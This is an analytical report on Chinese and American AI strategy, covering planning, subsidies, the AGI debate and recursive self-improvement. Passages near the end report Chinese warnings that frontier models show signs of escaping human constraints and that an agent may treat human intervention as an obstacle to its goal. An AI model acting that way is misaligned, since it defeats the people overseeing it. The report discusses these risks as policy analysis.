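Finally, Beijing wants international standing. Chinese leaders describe AI as an "international public good" and offer to help countries in the Global South develop it. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation and warned against AI becoming an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The United States Studies Centre thinks Beijing wants to lead in AI governance and be other countries' preferred supplier. According to Fudan University's summary of a July 2026 speech, Xi also asked how people should get along with "thinking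 machines" and how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions.

### How a plan becomes a data centre

According to a ChinaTalk article, new priorities often become visible at Politburo study sessions, regular two-hour meetings where top leaders learn about a subject Xi has chosen. State media then publish a summary, from which officials and companies learn what he cares about. The State Council turns the priority into a national document such as AI Plus, and the National Development and Reform Commission, the main planning agency, coordinates the work.

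Ministries write more detailed plans for their own sectors. Four months after AI Plus, the industry ministry (MIIT) and seven other agencies drew up the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). They want three to five general industrial models and 1,000 industrial agents in use in factories by 2027. Another plan covers energy companies, and the uses CSET lists include predicting when equipment will fail and replacing people in dangerous mining work. The industry ministry followed up the 2017 plan similarly, with a three-year programme in December of that year.

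Local governments then compete to comply, because their officials win promotion by delivering visible results in the sectors that Beijing favours. For example, Chongqing's city government announced in December 2025 that it would pass 70 per cent penetration by 2026, a year before the national deadline, and 80 per cent by 2027. Seven months later, its *重庆市"十五五"人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) ("Chongqing's AI Development Plan for the 15th Five-Year Plan Period") set a target of more than 250 billion yuan for the city's core AI industry by 2030. That would be a quarter of the State Council's 2017 target for the entire country.

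China's national, provincial and city governments all fund AI. American Affairs describes a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan, about $8.2 billion, which requires provinces to contribute their own money. Many cities also issue compute vouchers, which typically pay 30 to 60 per cent of a company's bill for rented computing power. Hangzhou, where DeepSeek and Alibaba are based, has offered single vouchers worth up to $1.1 million. It also pays companies 1 million yuan for making a model open source and 5 million yuan for an AI product for manufacturing or heavy industry.

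Private companies do most of China's AI development. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, point out that the country's technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets. Charles Sun of Yale writes in the DigiChina forum that the state does not tell companies which models to build. Instead, it makes the choices it prefers cheaper. The finance ministry has proposed giving domestic products a 20 per cent price advantage when officials compare bids, and some data centres that use Chinese AI chips reportedly pay half as much for power. Zhipu adapted its models to Huawei's chips before the Five-Year Plan was final, because public-sector customers had in effect begun to require it.

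This system makes it misleading to treat every Chinese AI project as Xi's decision. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told the Center for Humane Technology in December 2025 that this was the biggest American misconception about China and AI. Sheehan said Xi is extremely powerful, but most decisions involve details that neither he nor other senior officials deal with. The mistaken belief that one man directs a national AI project often accompanies mirror-imaging.

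### Where the system produces waste

The same incentives that make local officials act quickly also make them copy one another. In April 2025 the consultancy Trivium China (2025) predicted that overenthusiastic officials would "blindly back local champions". Three months later Xi complained that provinces kept proposing the same few projects, in AI, computing power and electric vehicles. "Do all provinces in the country have to develop industries in these directions?" he asked.

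Kendra Schaefer of Trivium writes in the DigiChina forum that local governments raced to build data centres to meet regional and national targets, often without checking whether the grid could support them or whether anyone would use them. State-owned companies and government agencies added to the problem by running their own small installations instead of renting from large cloud companies. As a result, scarce AI chips are scattered among many sites that use them inefficiently. The Five-Year Plan calls for "orderly development" of computing infrastructure and a national network that sends work to idle machines. Schaefer reads this as Beijing taking back control over where data centres go.

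Some provinces have found a useful role without instructions from Beijing. Guizhou, a poor, mountainous province with little AI research, has cheap hydroelectric power and a cool climate, and more than fifty data centres now operate there. But American Affairs estimates that together they have only about as much AI computing power as 47,000 Nvidia H100 chips, roughly a quarter of what the American company xAI controls at one site in Memphis.

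Beijing has also had trouble moving research from universities to companies. Ben Murphy, who manages translations at CSET, notes that state universities and institutes produce a much larger share of scientific breakthroughs in China than in the United States. Beijing asked companies to lead innovation in the last Five-Year Plan, and it devotes a whole chapter of the new one to the same request. Murphy takes this as a tacit admission that the problem has got worse. The Carnegie Endowment adds that a hospital may need months or years to fit AI into its work, but investors have become impatient and local governments are short of money. Many AI Plus projects could therefore stall after they launch.

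The plan may still succeed. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015, helped Chinese companies lead the world in electric vehicles and renewable energy, although it had less success with aircraft and chips. Beijing tolerates considerable waste if a few strong companies emerge. But announcements are poor evidence of results, and a city that reports 80 per cent AI penetration in 2027 may have reached that figure mainly by changing its definitions.

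### How Sheehan, Chan and Di read the strategy

Sheehan sees AI as a tool for goals the party already had. The documents mostly support him, since growth, stability, stronger industry and independence from foreign suppliers were party aims long before ChatGPT. Xi sometimes speaks of AI in grander terms. In January 2026 he called it an "epoch-making technological transformation", according to Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI 'epoch-making' as China's focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026). But he ranked it alongside quantum computing and biotechnology, which suggests that he sees it as one of several important technologies rather than the one that will decide everything.

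Kyle Chan of Brookings, who studies Chinese industrial policy, argues in *China is running multiple AI races* that Chinese companies are racing to make AI more efficient, get it adopted and build it into physical products. His examples include Moonshot, which trains a model to work with less precise numbers so that it needs less memory, and ByteDance, which helped launch a phone whose assistant can operate other apps. But such assistants soon had trouble getting access to popular apps such as WeChat.

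Chan uses the word "race" loosely. Chinese companies are in a hurry, but he does not identify a finish line or a prize that only the first country would win. According to the description of a May 2026 New York Times podcast, *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, he finds it hard to call the competition a race at all because the two countries have such different goals. His essay is most useful as a warning against judging China only by how close its models are to the best American one.

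Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing who often talks with government officials, comes much closer to describing a race. In *China's AI Strategy* (2025), he argues that the competition will be decided outside the US and China, where more than six billion people live. He thinks whichever country's AI gets their data and money will improve faster. He wants China to use subsidies, loans and diplomatic pressure to spread cheap or free Chinese AI, "even at a loss if necessary", with what he calls a land-grabbing (跑马圈地) mentality. He compares the use of open models to Mao's civil war strategy of "encircling the cities from the countryside" (农村包围城市), in which the Communists built up strength in rural areas before attacking the cities.

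Di's strategy has a weakness, because a company in Kenya that downloads a Chinese open-weight model and runs it on its own computers sends no data or money back to China. Chinese companies would benefit only if such users later paid for Chinese cloud services, robots or cars, as some may. The strategy would also be expensive, and it depends on a price advantage that American companies have begun to erode.

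Di was advising the government, not announcing its policy. AI Plus promotes open-source models and help for developing countries, but it contains nothing about selling at a loss. In her introduction to the English translation of Di's essay, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German research institute on China, notes that the contest for other countries has already begun. She also thinks Di pays too little attention to a possible AI bubble in China and to what she calls Xi's "messianic" belief that AI can fix all the country's problems.

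### Did China choose diffusion, or did chip shortages impose it?

One view is that Beijing has different priorities from Silicon Valley. American Affairs calls Beijing's focus on diffusion a "sincere and potentially well-founded judgment" about where the benefits of AI will appear. The opposing view is that China would have copied the American approach if it could have bought enough chips.

The dates favour the first view, because China's emphasis on applications began before the main American chip controls. A Chinese government plan from 2016, translated by CSET as *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, already promoted AI as a source of new businesses and growth across many industries. The 2017 plan said AI development should be "market-dominant" and oriented towards applications. In DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's April 2025 remarks, Kristy Loke traces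 his emphasis on applications to principles from 2020, under which economic value should guide China's scientific priorities. With an ageing population and weak demand, China would have had good reasons to spread AI even with unlimited chips.

The 2017 plan put great weight on basic theory and on being first, while AI Plus puts much more on use. A shortage of chips is a plausible reason for the shift. Developers in China describe the shortage as a constraint. At Davos in January 2026, Moonshot's president, Zhang Yutong, said the company had known from the start that "we don't have the luxury to just scale up the compute". Chan thinks that export controls, along with smaller budgets, make it nearly impossible for Chinese companies to compete with American ones on computing power alone. The shortage also helps explain why companies give their models away, because a company with too few chips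 to serve every customer loses less by letting others run its models.

Official accounts sometimes make the choice look freer than it was. Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy* reports that Gong Ke, who directs an AI strategy institute at Nankai University, said AI Plus contains no mention of chips. In fact, the State Council calls for breakthroughs in AI chips and in "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. The Five-Year Plan also calls for feasibility studies for such clusters, so Beijing clearly wants more computing power than it has.

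After Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200, Beijing limited imports to protect Chinese chipmakers. This is the best evidence that China's leadership wants more from AI than the most advanced models as soon as possible. If it believed the next few months of model development would decide who leads in AI, it would probably have bought every chip it could. Beijing accepted slower progress now in return for less dependence on foreign chips later, which makes sense if it expects a long competition.

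China therefore pursues diffusion mostly by choice, though its heavy emphasis on efficiency comes mostly from the chip shortage. Its support for open models has both causes, because Beijing liked open source before the shortage and has more reason to like it now. If China gets enough chips in the next few years, its companies will probably build much larger models, and AI Plus will probably continue.

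### Does Beijing want to lead?

China's leadership does care about winning. The 2030 goal covers leadership in inventing, producing and using AI, and Di's plan would add influence over what other countries use. In April 2025 Xi spoke of how to "win superiority" in AI and told officials to "face disparities head-on". *Xi urges sound AI advancement* (Cao, 2025), a front-page report in the state-run China Daily, summed up the aim as "first-mover advantage" and a "competitive edge". In January 2026 Xi told the Politburo that industries of the future, which include embodied AI, were important for "seizing initiative in development", according to Xinhua's *Xi urges breakthroughs in development of industries of the future* (2026).

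The tone has also become more confident. Meicen Sun, quoted in MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), recalls that five years earlier Chinese science officials mainly wanted to avoid falling too far behind the United States. In the new Five-Year Plan, China expects to take "a leading or co-leading position globally in more fields". Chorzempa finds the plan's language strikingly similar to that of the American AI plan. The Chinese plan refers to "fierce international competition" and uses military metaphors for research, and both governments want to accelerate almost everything.

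Some of this is standard party language. The same planners also want China to be strong in manufacturing, aerospace and transport, and promise breakthroughs in nuclear fusion and deep-sea exploration. Specialists disagree about what Xi would count as winning. Loke thinks Chinese leaders believe they can win through adoption. Triolo thinks they see falling behind in AI as an existential threat, and he summed up their attitude as "game on for AI supremacy". Both could be right if Beijing's main fear is that the United States will cut China off from the technology, since a country with its own chips and widespread AI would be much less vulnerable to that.

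American officials are right that China wants to lead in AI, and Beijing's plans show that it watches and responds to its rivals. The evidence that the two countries share a goal is weaker. Chinese planners want to be early because they expect it to bring strong industries, customers and influence over standards, and they have set targets at intervals up to 2035. China can pursue those benefits with models several months behind the best American ones, as it has since 2023.

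## Is China trying to build artificial general intelligence?

Several Chinese companies and scientists say they want to build AGI. China's government supports some of them, and in March 2026 its planners wrote AGI into the Five-Year Plan as something to explore. But there is little sign that the government itself is trying to build AGI before the United States does. Specialists who have read the same documents disagree about whether it is, partly because they interpret the Chinese term for AGI differently.

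For years several AI experts insisted that China was not "AGI-pilled", slang for convinced that AGI is coming and will change everything (Thompson, 2026, *How China Thinks About AI*). Overestimating or underestimating China's pursuit of AGI could be harmful. In September 2026 a former Obama administration official proposed that the United States consider military strikes on Chinese data centres to keep China from reaching AGI (Wilkins, 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*).

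### Evidence against a state project

The State Council never mentions AGI in AI Plus, its main programme for spreading AI. Beijing also shows no visible sign of pooling its computing power for one big project, since China's AI chips are scattered among many sites. Chinese companies spend far less on AI than American ones, and Beijing has limited imports of American chips that would have helped them train larger models.

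Some prominent Chinese figures think AGI is the wrong priority. Qian cites two of them in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, although she thinks China is more interested in AGI than they suggest. Gong Ke, a strategist at Nankai University, thinks getting practical AI to everyone is more important for China than AGI. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, says that China uses AI to solve development problems while Americans pursue AGI to answer philosophical questions. In June 2026, the party journal *Red Flag Manuscripts* published an essay by Yang Jianlei, who wrote that people do not really want AI to be a separate "mind" and called it a new tool of production.

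Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. AI Plus is about adoption, so it isn't the most likely place for a government to announce a research goal. Spending is low partly because Chinese companies have limited money and limited access to chips. The scattering of chips is stronger evidence, because a government that urgently wanted AGI and was short of chips would have even more reason to put them in one place.

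### Johnson's case for a state drive

Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, calls AGI a "top-priority project" of the party's planners. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025), he argues that Beijing is pursuing both AGI and the widespread use of AI. He says widespread use brings in money and makes the party look successful, while research on the most advanced models could lead to an AGI that China controls. He therefore considers AI Plus part of an AGI strategy, even though the State Council did not describe it as one.

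Johnson is right that a government can want both. But the passages he quotes support a weaker conclusion than his title does.

| Document or meeting | Does the passage name AGI (通用人工智能)? | Subject of the passage |
|---|---|---|
| State Council plan, 2017 | Yes | Mathematical models and theory, one item in a list of research topics |
| Xi's speech to the Politburo, 2018 | No | Breakthroughs at the frontiers of AI |
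| Beijing city measures, 2023 | Yes | Shared computing, data, research on large models, and new paths to AGI |
| Shanghai notice, April 2025 | Yes, in Johnson's translation | Embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence |
| Xi's speech to the Politburo, April 2025 | No | Winning the advantage in AI, with Chinese hardware and software |
| Industry ministry meeting, June 2025 | No | General-purpose and industry-specific models |
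| AI Plus, August 2025 | No | Agents, smart devices and scientific models |

In these passages, cities mention AGI, but national leaders after 2017 do not. Johnson infers the leaders' support, writing that Xi's 2018 speech "presupposed AGI ambitions even if the term itself was not used" and treating the April 2025 speech as a tacit endorsement. If support for advanced AI always counts as support for AGI, almost nothing Beijing does could disprove the theory. Johnson also misses better evidence from April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, when the Politburo called for attention to the development of 通用人工智能.

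His evidence about institutions is stronger. In 2020 Beijing's city government and two national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. Its director, the computer vision researcher Zhu Song-chun, has the job of building agents with the core mental abilities of humans. A software institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences opened its own AGI centre in 2024. The Chinese state is clearly paying for AGI research, but it also pays for research on nuclear fusion and the deep sea, so the funding doesn't show that AGI is its top priority.

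William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who study Chinese science at CSET, have long argued that the state backs several routes to AGI, including brain-inspired and embodied AI as well as large language models. If they are right, anyone who compares only the two countries' spending on language models will underestimate China's effort. The documents from Beijing and Shanghai support their point about the variety of routes, because both cities included embodied and brain-inspired systems. It is much less clear how much money each route receives.

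### What does 通用人工智能 mean?

The word 通用 can mean "general" or "general-purpose". So 通用人工智能 could refer to AGI, or just to AI that is useful for many tasks, as ChatGPT is.

Hannas and Chang consider it settled that the Chinese term 通用人工智能 means AGI. They told Mercy Kuo in an interview for The Diplomat that the researcher Pei Wang proposed the term to name the same concept. Wang was a colleague of Ben Goertzel, who popularised the English term in the early 2000s. Hannas and Chang's team has studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and found that writers use the two terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. Fan Yaolin, a researcher at an industry ministry centre, did this in a November 2026 essay for Guangming Daily, *我们需要什么样的通用人工智能* ("What Kind of AGI Do We Need?").

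But Chinese officials have also used the term for technology that already existed. Beijing's 2023 measures, which were tied to a plan that ended in 2025, included applying 通用人工智能 to medicine, finance and self-driving cars. Inner Mongolia and Anhui held contests for new applications of it, and Anhui's involved more than 300 teams. These officials can hardly have been planning to use a machine that matched humans at most intellectual tasks. Hannas and Chang are right that the term often means AGI, but they go too far in concluding that "both sides are talking the same endgame", because people can agree on a word and still want different things from the technology.

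The 2026 Five-Year Plan is clearer. Its planners want to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence", in Qian's translation. In the next sentence they call for progress on 通用大模型, or general-purpose large models. Qian accepts that 通用人工智能, the term she translates as AGI, could safely be read as "general-purpose AI" in 2017. She argues that this reading no longer works because the planners now treat AGI and general-purpose large models as separate tracks. Her argument is convincing, because China already had general-purpose AI in 2026 and its planners would not have needed to explore how to get it.

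The sentence is still a weak commitment because it sets no date, budget or test of success, while the same planners promise "unconventional measures" for breakthroughs in chips. Qian notes that the plan's executive summary does not mention AGI. The wording also resembles the Beijing city government's promise three years earlier to explore "new paths toward AGI", so the idea may have started with cities and scientists rather than with Xi.

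### A route to AGI through the physical world

Qian, of the Oxford China Policy Lab, thinks Beijing is "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". She argues more broadly that many Chinese scientists do want AGI but imagine a different way of achieving it.

In the American version, recursive self-improvement happens in software, as AI takes over coding and research. Sam Altman hopes to have a fully automated AI building its own successor in 2028. Chinese researchers have often described a loop that runs through the physical world instead. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), explains it as building a brain and then giving it hands and feet. Qian breaks the process into three steps:

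1. Researchers build a model that can handle images and sound as well as text. They add a world model, which predicts how the surroundings will change after an action. A reasoning model searches through steps expressed in language, but a world model simulates physical consequences.
2. They put the system into a robot or another machine that can act. The physical world is more complicated than any simulation, so it produces information that the system could not get from text.
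3. The results of each action become a training signal. The system updates its model, acts again, and gradually improves.

Wu Yongming, the chief executive of Alibaba, argues that an AI trained only on a fixed body of data is limited to what people have already expressed. He expects AI to improve its own training systems and model designs as it does more in the physical world. Zhang Bo, who pioneered embodied AI in China in the 1980s, describes a similar progression from language models that interact with people, to agents that interact with virtual worlds, to embodied AI that interacts with the physical world.

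Alibaba and Ant Group have released models meant as brains for robots, and Ant describes its model as a step towards AGI. Local governments have paid for training camps where hundreds of robots produce data by practising everyday tasks, partly under human remote control. Researchers at Tsinghua University have proposed a "self-evolving" robot that would update its own memory, goals and model from experience.

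This loop would probably be slower than the American one. A company with enough chips can run thousands of coding experiments at once, but a robot has to pick up each cup in real time, and somebody has to repair it when it breaks. A government that believed in this route would have less reason to think a few months' lead in language models would be decisive, and it would see China's factories as a major advantage.

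The theory may also be popular out of self-interest, since Chinese companies are short of chips and have a reason to prefer a theory of intelligence in which chips are not the main constraint. Qian accepts this and thinks necessity and real belief developed together. She applies the same reasoning to the United States, which has plenty of chips but a weaker manufacturing base, and has settled on a theory in which computing power is decisive.

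The contrast between the two countries can also be exaggerated. DeepSeek has bet on mathematics and code, natural language, and multimodal models, and has shown no clear interest in robots. Zhipu treats coding agents as central. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, considers embodied AI crucial but expects large language models to remain the foundation. In the United States, Google DeepMind and World Labs are also building world models. Qian has found a common tendency among Chinese scientists, but her own examples show that it is not a national consensus.

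### Zheng Nanning's briefing to the Politburo

The best evidence that these ideas have reached China's leaders is that Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, addressed the Politburo study session on AI that Xi chaired in April 2025. According to Qian, Zheng thinks AGI will have to sense its physical and social surroundings, act on them and adjust to them, as well as process data. Three months later, Zheng told China's most important AI conference that AI should take a high-level goal, divide it into tasks, act, and use the results to refine its own behaviour.

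Zheng spoke to the Politburo in April, but we don't know whether he persuaded it, since leaders don't necessarily adopt the views of the specialists they invite to explain a subject. We also can't be sure from his July speech exactly what he said in April, and the parts of Xi's remarks at the session that Johnson quotes do not mention AGI.

Qian also points out that the Five-Year Plan's list of multimodal, agentic, embodied and swarm intelligence closely follows what AI scientists had been saying about AGI. This suggests that the scientists may have influenced the planners, although swarm intelligence was already among the research topics in the State Council's 2017 plan. The scientists could also have borrowed the planners' language to win funding, as Qian says state-backed labs do when they justify AGI research as part of AI Plus.

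### Labs that automate their own research

Chinese labs can work towards AGI without the government deciding that they should. Qian gives two examples of labs that were doing something close to recursive self-improvement without using the phrase.

In September 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute published work on a system that records how AI agents use tools and feeds those records back into the model's training. The institute called this a "self-evolving closed loop" (自进化闭环) and said the system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026 MiniMax, which other Chinese companies see as purely commercial, said AI was generating 80 per cent of its new code. Anthropic has reported a similar share for Claude, according to Huxiu's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* ("Recursive Self-Improvement Becomes AI's New Focus", 2026).

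Qian doubts that the Chinese labs were hiding anything. Automated coding saves money and speeds up research whether or not a company believes in AGI, so it is poor evidence of a plan to build AGI. It also falls well short of full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI would find its own weaknesses, propose changes, make them, have them independently tested, and need less human help each time. The Huxiu article finds only partial versions of this in any country.

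Qian's examples show how analysts who listen for Silicon Valley's terms can misread China in two ways. They may overstate its similarity to the US by assuming that a Chinese speaker who says "AGI" expects a sudden takeoff driven by software. They may also overstate the difference by assuming that Chinese labs are not working on recursive self-improvement because they do not hear it mentioned.

By late 2026 Chinese researchers were using the American vocabulary much more often. In March, Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's AI model, told policymakers and investors at the state-backed Zhongguancun Forum that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year (Chow, *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, 2026). In September, researchers from leading Chinese universities and technology companies published a report, "The Last AI Built by Humans" (CNA, *Chinese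 researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, 2026). It has 35 authors (The Rundown AI, *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors*, 2026) and sets out five levels of self-improving AI.

Most current systems are at the second or third level of self-improvement, according to another Huxiu article, *递归自我改进（RSI）成为AI新热词* ("Recursive Self-Improvement Becomes AI's New Buzzword", 2026). These systems can look for ways to improve and decide what experience they need. At the fifth level, an AI could change how it improves. Two obstacles are that models tend to forget old skills when they learn new ones, and that good judgement about which research to pursue is hard to automate.

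Company leaders have also become more direct. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, called recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI and warned that it would create risks for human oversight, according to Li (2026) in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*. *Trump on superintelligence*, a November 2026 LessWrong post by jacquesthibs, reports that Zhipu hopes its next model will be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has described recursive self-improvement as "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies are starting to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. But Alibaba's Wu said in 2025 that AGI was a certainty and that superintelligence was the ultimate goal.

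Executives may say such things to attract investors, and Zhang Peng described his loop in an interview shortly before Zhipu sold shares to the public. Chinese commentators are also suspicious of American companies' motives. The September article on Huxiu raises the possibility that talk of recursive self-improvement is a carefully packaged "panic business" (恐慌生意), because expensive safety reviews would favour the few companies that could afford them.

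### The *Qiushi* article

On 16 November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an article about global AI governance under the name Qing Yuan. In an unusually stark warning, Qing wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. Qing added that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI could develop goals that differed from what humans expected, and might even threaten human survival.

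According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan considers this passage in *Qiushi* the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The Central Committee publishes *Qiushi*, so its editors would not print such a claim carelessly. The journal's website repeated the passage word for word eleven days later. But a bylined article has less authority than a speech by Xi or a State Council plan, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

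The translation is uncertain too. Chinese writers usually call the mathematician I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion 智能爆炸, and both Huxiu articles use that term. The *Qiushi* article uses 爆发, which can also mean a burst or an outbreak, and some Chinese readers take it in this looser sense. On that reading, Qing was warning about a rapid surge in AI capabilities, not necessarily about an AI that keeps improving itself. But elsewhere in the article, Qing says advanced agents show signs of continual self-evolution, which makes it plausible that the warning was about self-improving AI.

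The warning is one sentence in a long article, and it comes after passages on faked recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing never names AGI or superintelligence and does not call for slower development. Qing proposes better monitoring, common technical standards and international cooperation that starts with less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief, and accuses "certain countries" of using export controls to split the AI industry. The article appeared three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, so it may have been partly intended for foreign readers.

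Other Chinese officials have described the danger differently. In September, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six AI risks, including a threat to the political system (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). Thorbecke (2026) notes in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* that Chen did not mention human extinction and worried most about AI being used to damage social stability. The same month, Beijing dismissed American warnings about AI destroying humanity as "fearmongering".

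Chinese specialists take the risk of losing control of AI seriously. Four days after the *Qiushi* article, Fang Binxing, a cyber security expert at the Chinese Academy of Engineering, told a conference that AI did not need consciousness to be dangerous. An agent that gives its goal more weight than its restrictions may treat human intervention as an obstacle. Fang would let AI improve itself but would not let it approve its own evolution, according to Guangming Online. Fan, the industry ministry researcher, thinks safety has to be built into an AI's underlying structure because an AI may find ways around rules that people add later. But Eric Xu of Huawei wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough yet to face the risks that American companies discuss, as Thorbecke reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026).

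The *Qiushi* article makes it harder to argue that the party sees AI only as an economic tool, but it does not show that the party wants to build AGI first. A government that believed powerful AI could escape control might race to build it before a rival, or it might seek limits. Qing recommends keeping AI under human control while continuing to develop it.

### Signs of a state drive for AGI

Companies would hire AI researchers, automate coding and promise investors AGI under either commercial competition or a state drive to build AGI. Signs that commercial competition would not produce by itself are more useful for telling the two apart.

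| Sign | Has it appeared? |
|---|---|
| National leaders set a date, budget or test for AGI | No. The Five-Year Plan only calls for exploring paths to it |
| Beijing concentrates advanced chips in a few sites for chosen labs | No, though planners want feasibility studies for very large clusters |
| Beijing tries to get every advanced chip it can, including foreign ones | No. It has limited imports of Nvidia's H200 |
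| Beijing stops labs from publishing their best models | Not by July 2026, when Moonshot published Kimi K3 |
| Leaders say the first country to build AGI will dominate the others | No such public statement is known |
| State institutes work on AGI | Yes, since at least 2020 |
| Labs use AI to automate AI research | Yes, including at least one state-backed lab |

The two signs that have clearly appeared are the least informative, because governments fund many kinds of ambitious research and any software company would like cheaper programmers. The signs that would be hard to explain commercially are missing, except for a very weak one in the Five-Year Plan. On the evidence so far, China has an AGI effort led by companies and scientists, with some state support, but not a national race to AGI.

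China's approach could change quickly. It already plans to invest heavily in computing, and its government has more power than most to tell companies how to use their chips. If Beijing reversed its policy on imported chips and began moving the best hardware to one or two labs, that would be much stronger evidence that it was trying to build AGI than another mention of AGI in a speech. A secret programme is also possible, because satellite images can reveal a large data centre but not what its chips are training.

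## What does the United States want from AI, and how does China read it?

Americans argue about AI policy in public, so foreign analysts have plenty to read about Washington's aims, though much of it is contradictory. Since 2022 the US government has held at least two theories of how to win at AI. The Biden administration tried to keep a lead in the most powerful models by denying China the chips to build them. The Trump administration wants the world to run on American technology, though it has kept many of Biden's controls.

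### Denying chips to China and selling AI to everyone else

Biden's policy was about leadership in invention. If computing power decides who can train the best models, a country that controls the best chips can hold a rival back without knowing how the rival plans to use them. Officials called the approach "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies that matter for national security. In 2024 they extended the 2022 controls to high-bandwidth memory, more chip-making equipment and software tools. Cai Cuihong, a professor of American studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, points out in Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026) that the range of technologies under control kept growing.

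Trump's policy is more about getting other countries to use American AI. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, from July 2025, has three pillars: faster innovation, more infrastructure, and leadership in international diplomacy and security. Under the third, the administration wants to sell allies a full set of American chips, models and standards. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025), exports would make other countries less reliant on "systems from adversarial nations", spread American standards and "maintain technological dominance". David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, told reporters that there was "a global competition now to lead in artificial intelligence" and that America should win it, according to CIO Dive. Sacks measures victory by how much of the world uses American technology.

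These theories can lead to opposite policies. An official who wants to protect a lead in models will see every advanced chip in China as a loss, while one who cares about market share may see the same chip as a way to keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia. Trump accepted the market-share argument when he allowed sales of the H20 and H200, but his administration still restricts faster chips. He seems to have added this argument to Biden's theory about chips without choosing between them.

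An official could hold either theory without expecting anyone to build superintelligence. Better models might help China's armed forces long before that, and exports earn money in any case.

The administration talks about a race whichever theory it is following. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which brings together 15 federal agencies, companies, universities and national laboratories to use AI for science. Trump wrote in the order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission*, that America was "in a race for global technology dominance".

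### American policy in 2026

In 2026 the administration began to pay more attention to the dangers of American models. In June Trump signed an order on AI and cyber security that asks companies to give the government early access to their most advanced models. A draft had asked for 90 days of early access, but the final version asks for a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Trump did not present this as regulation, and wrote in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) that America leads partly because "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

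Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Access to models is officially voluntary, but an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare concluded that the government now had a licensing system in practice.

On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI. He had asked his social media followers to choose between that and "superior intelligence", and Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes went to "super". Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that SI covers whatever US law already defines as AI, so the legal meaning did not change. That definition includes any machine-based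 system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals people have set, so a spam filter would probably count. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress.

The new name makes official statements about the race easy to misread. On its website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* (SI.gov), the White House says that "America is in a race for Super Intelligence", which it defines as AI in general. The administration also repeats the Action Plan's argument that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards, with "SI" in place of "AI". But a reader who knows the technology industry's meaning of "superintelligence" could easily conclude that the US government had declared a race to build machines far more capable than people.

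The same day, executives from the leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. The vice president said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Five days later, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the force's task is to keep America in the lead and protect Americans' interests. Its members come from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office, and Trump wants it to consult consumers and religious groups as well as AI companies.

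Trump's remarks on AI safety have varied. In September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", as news agencies reported. In November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave America far behind China, but two weeks later he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". On 4 December he said of AI that "sometimes it might be too super" and "we have to be a little bit careful with that". He has been more consistent in insisting that safety rules must not take away America's lead, and that condition is probably a better guide to what he will accept than his views on the danger.

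### What an outsider may miss

American companies make most of the important decisions about American AI, and they are racing mainly against one another. Every frontier model from 2023 to 2025 was American, so a lab that lost the lead lost it to another American lab. The companies mention China when they lobby, but OpenAI would still have to compete with Anthropic and Google if China had no AI industry.

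The government is divided too. Cai warns Chinese readers against sorting American agencies into hawks and doves, because each has its own priorities:

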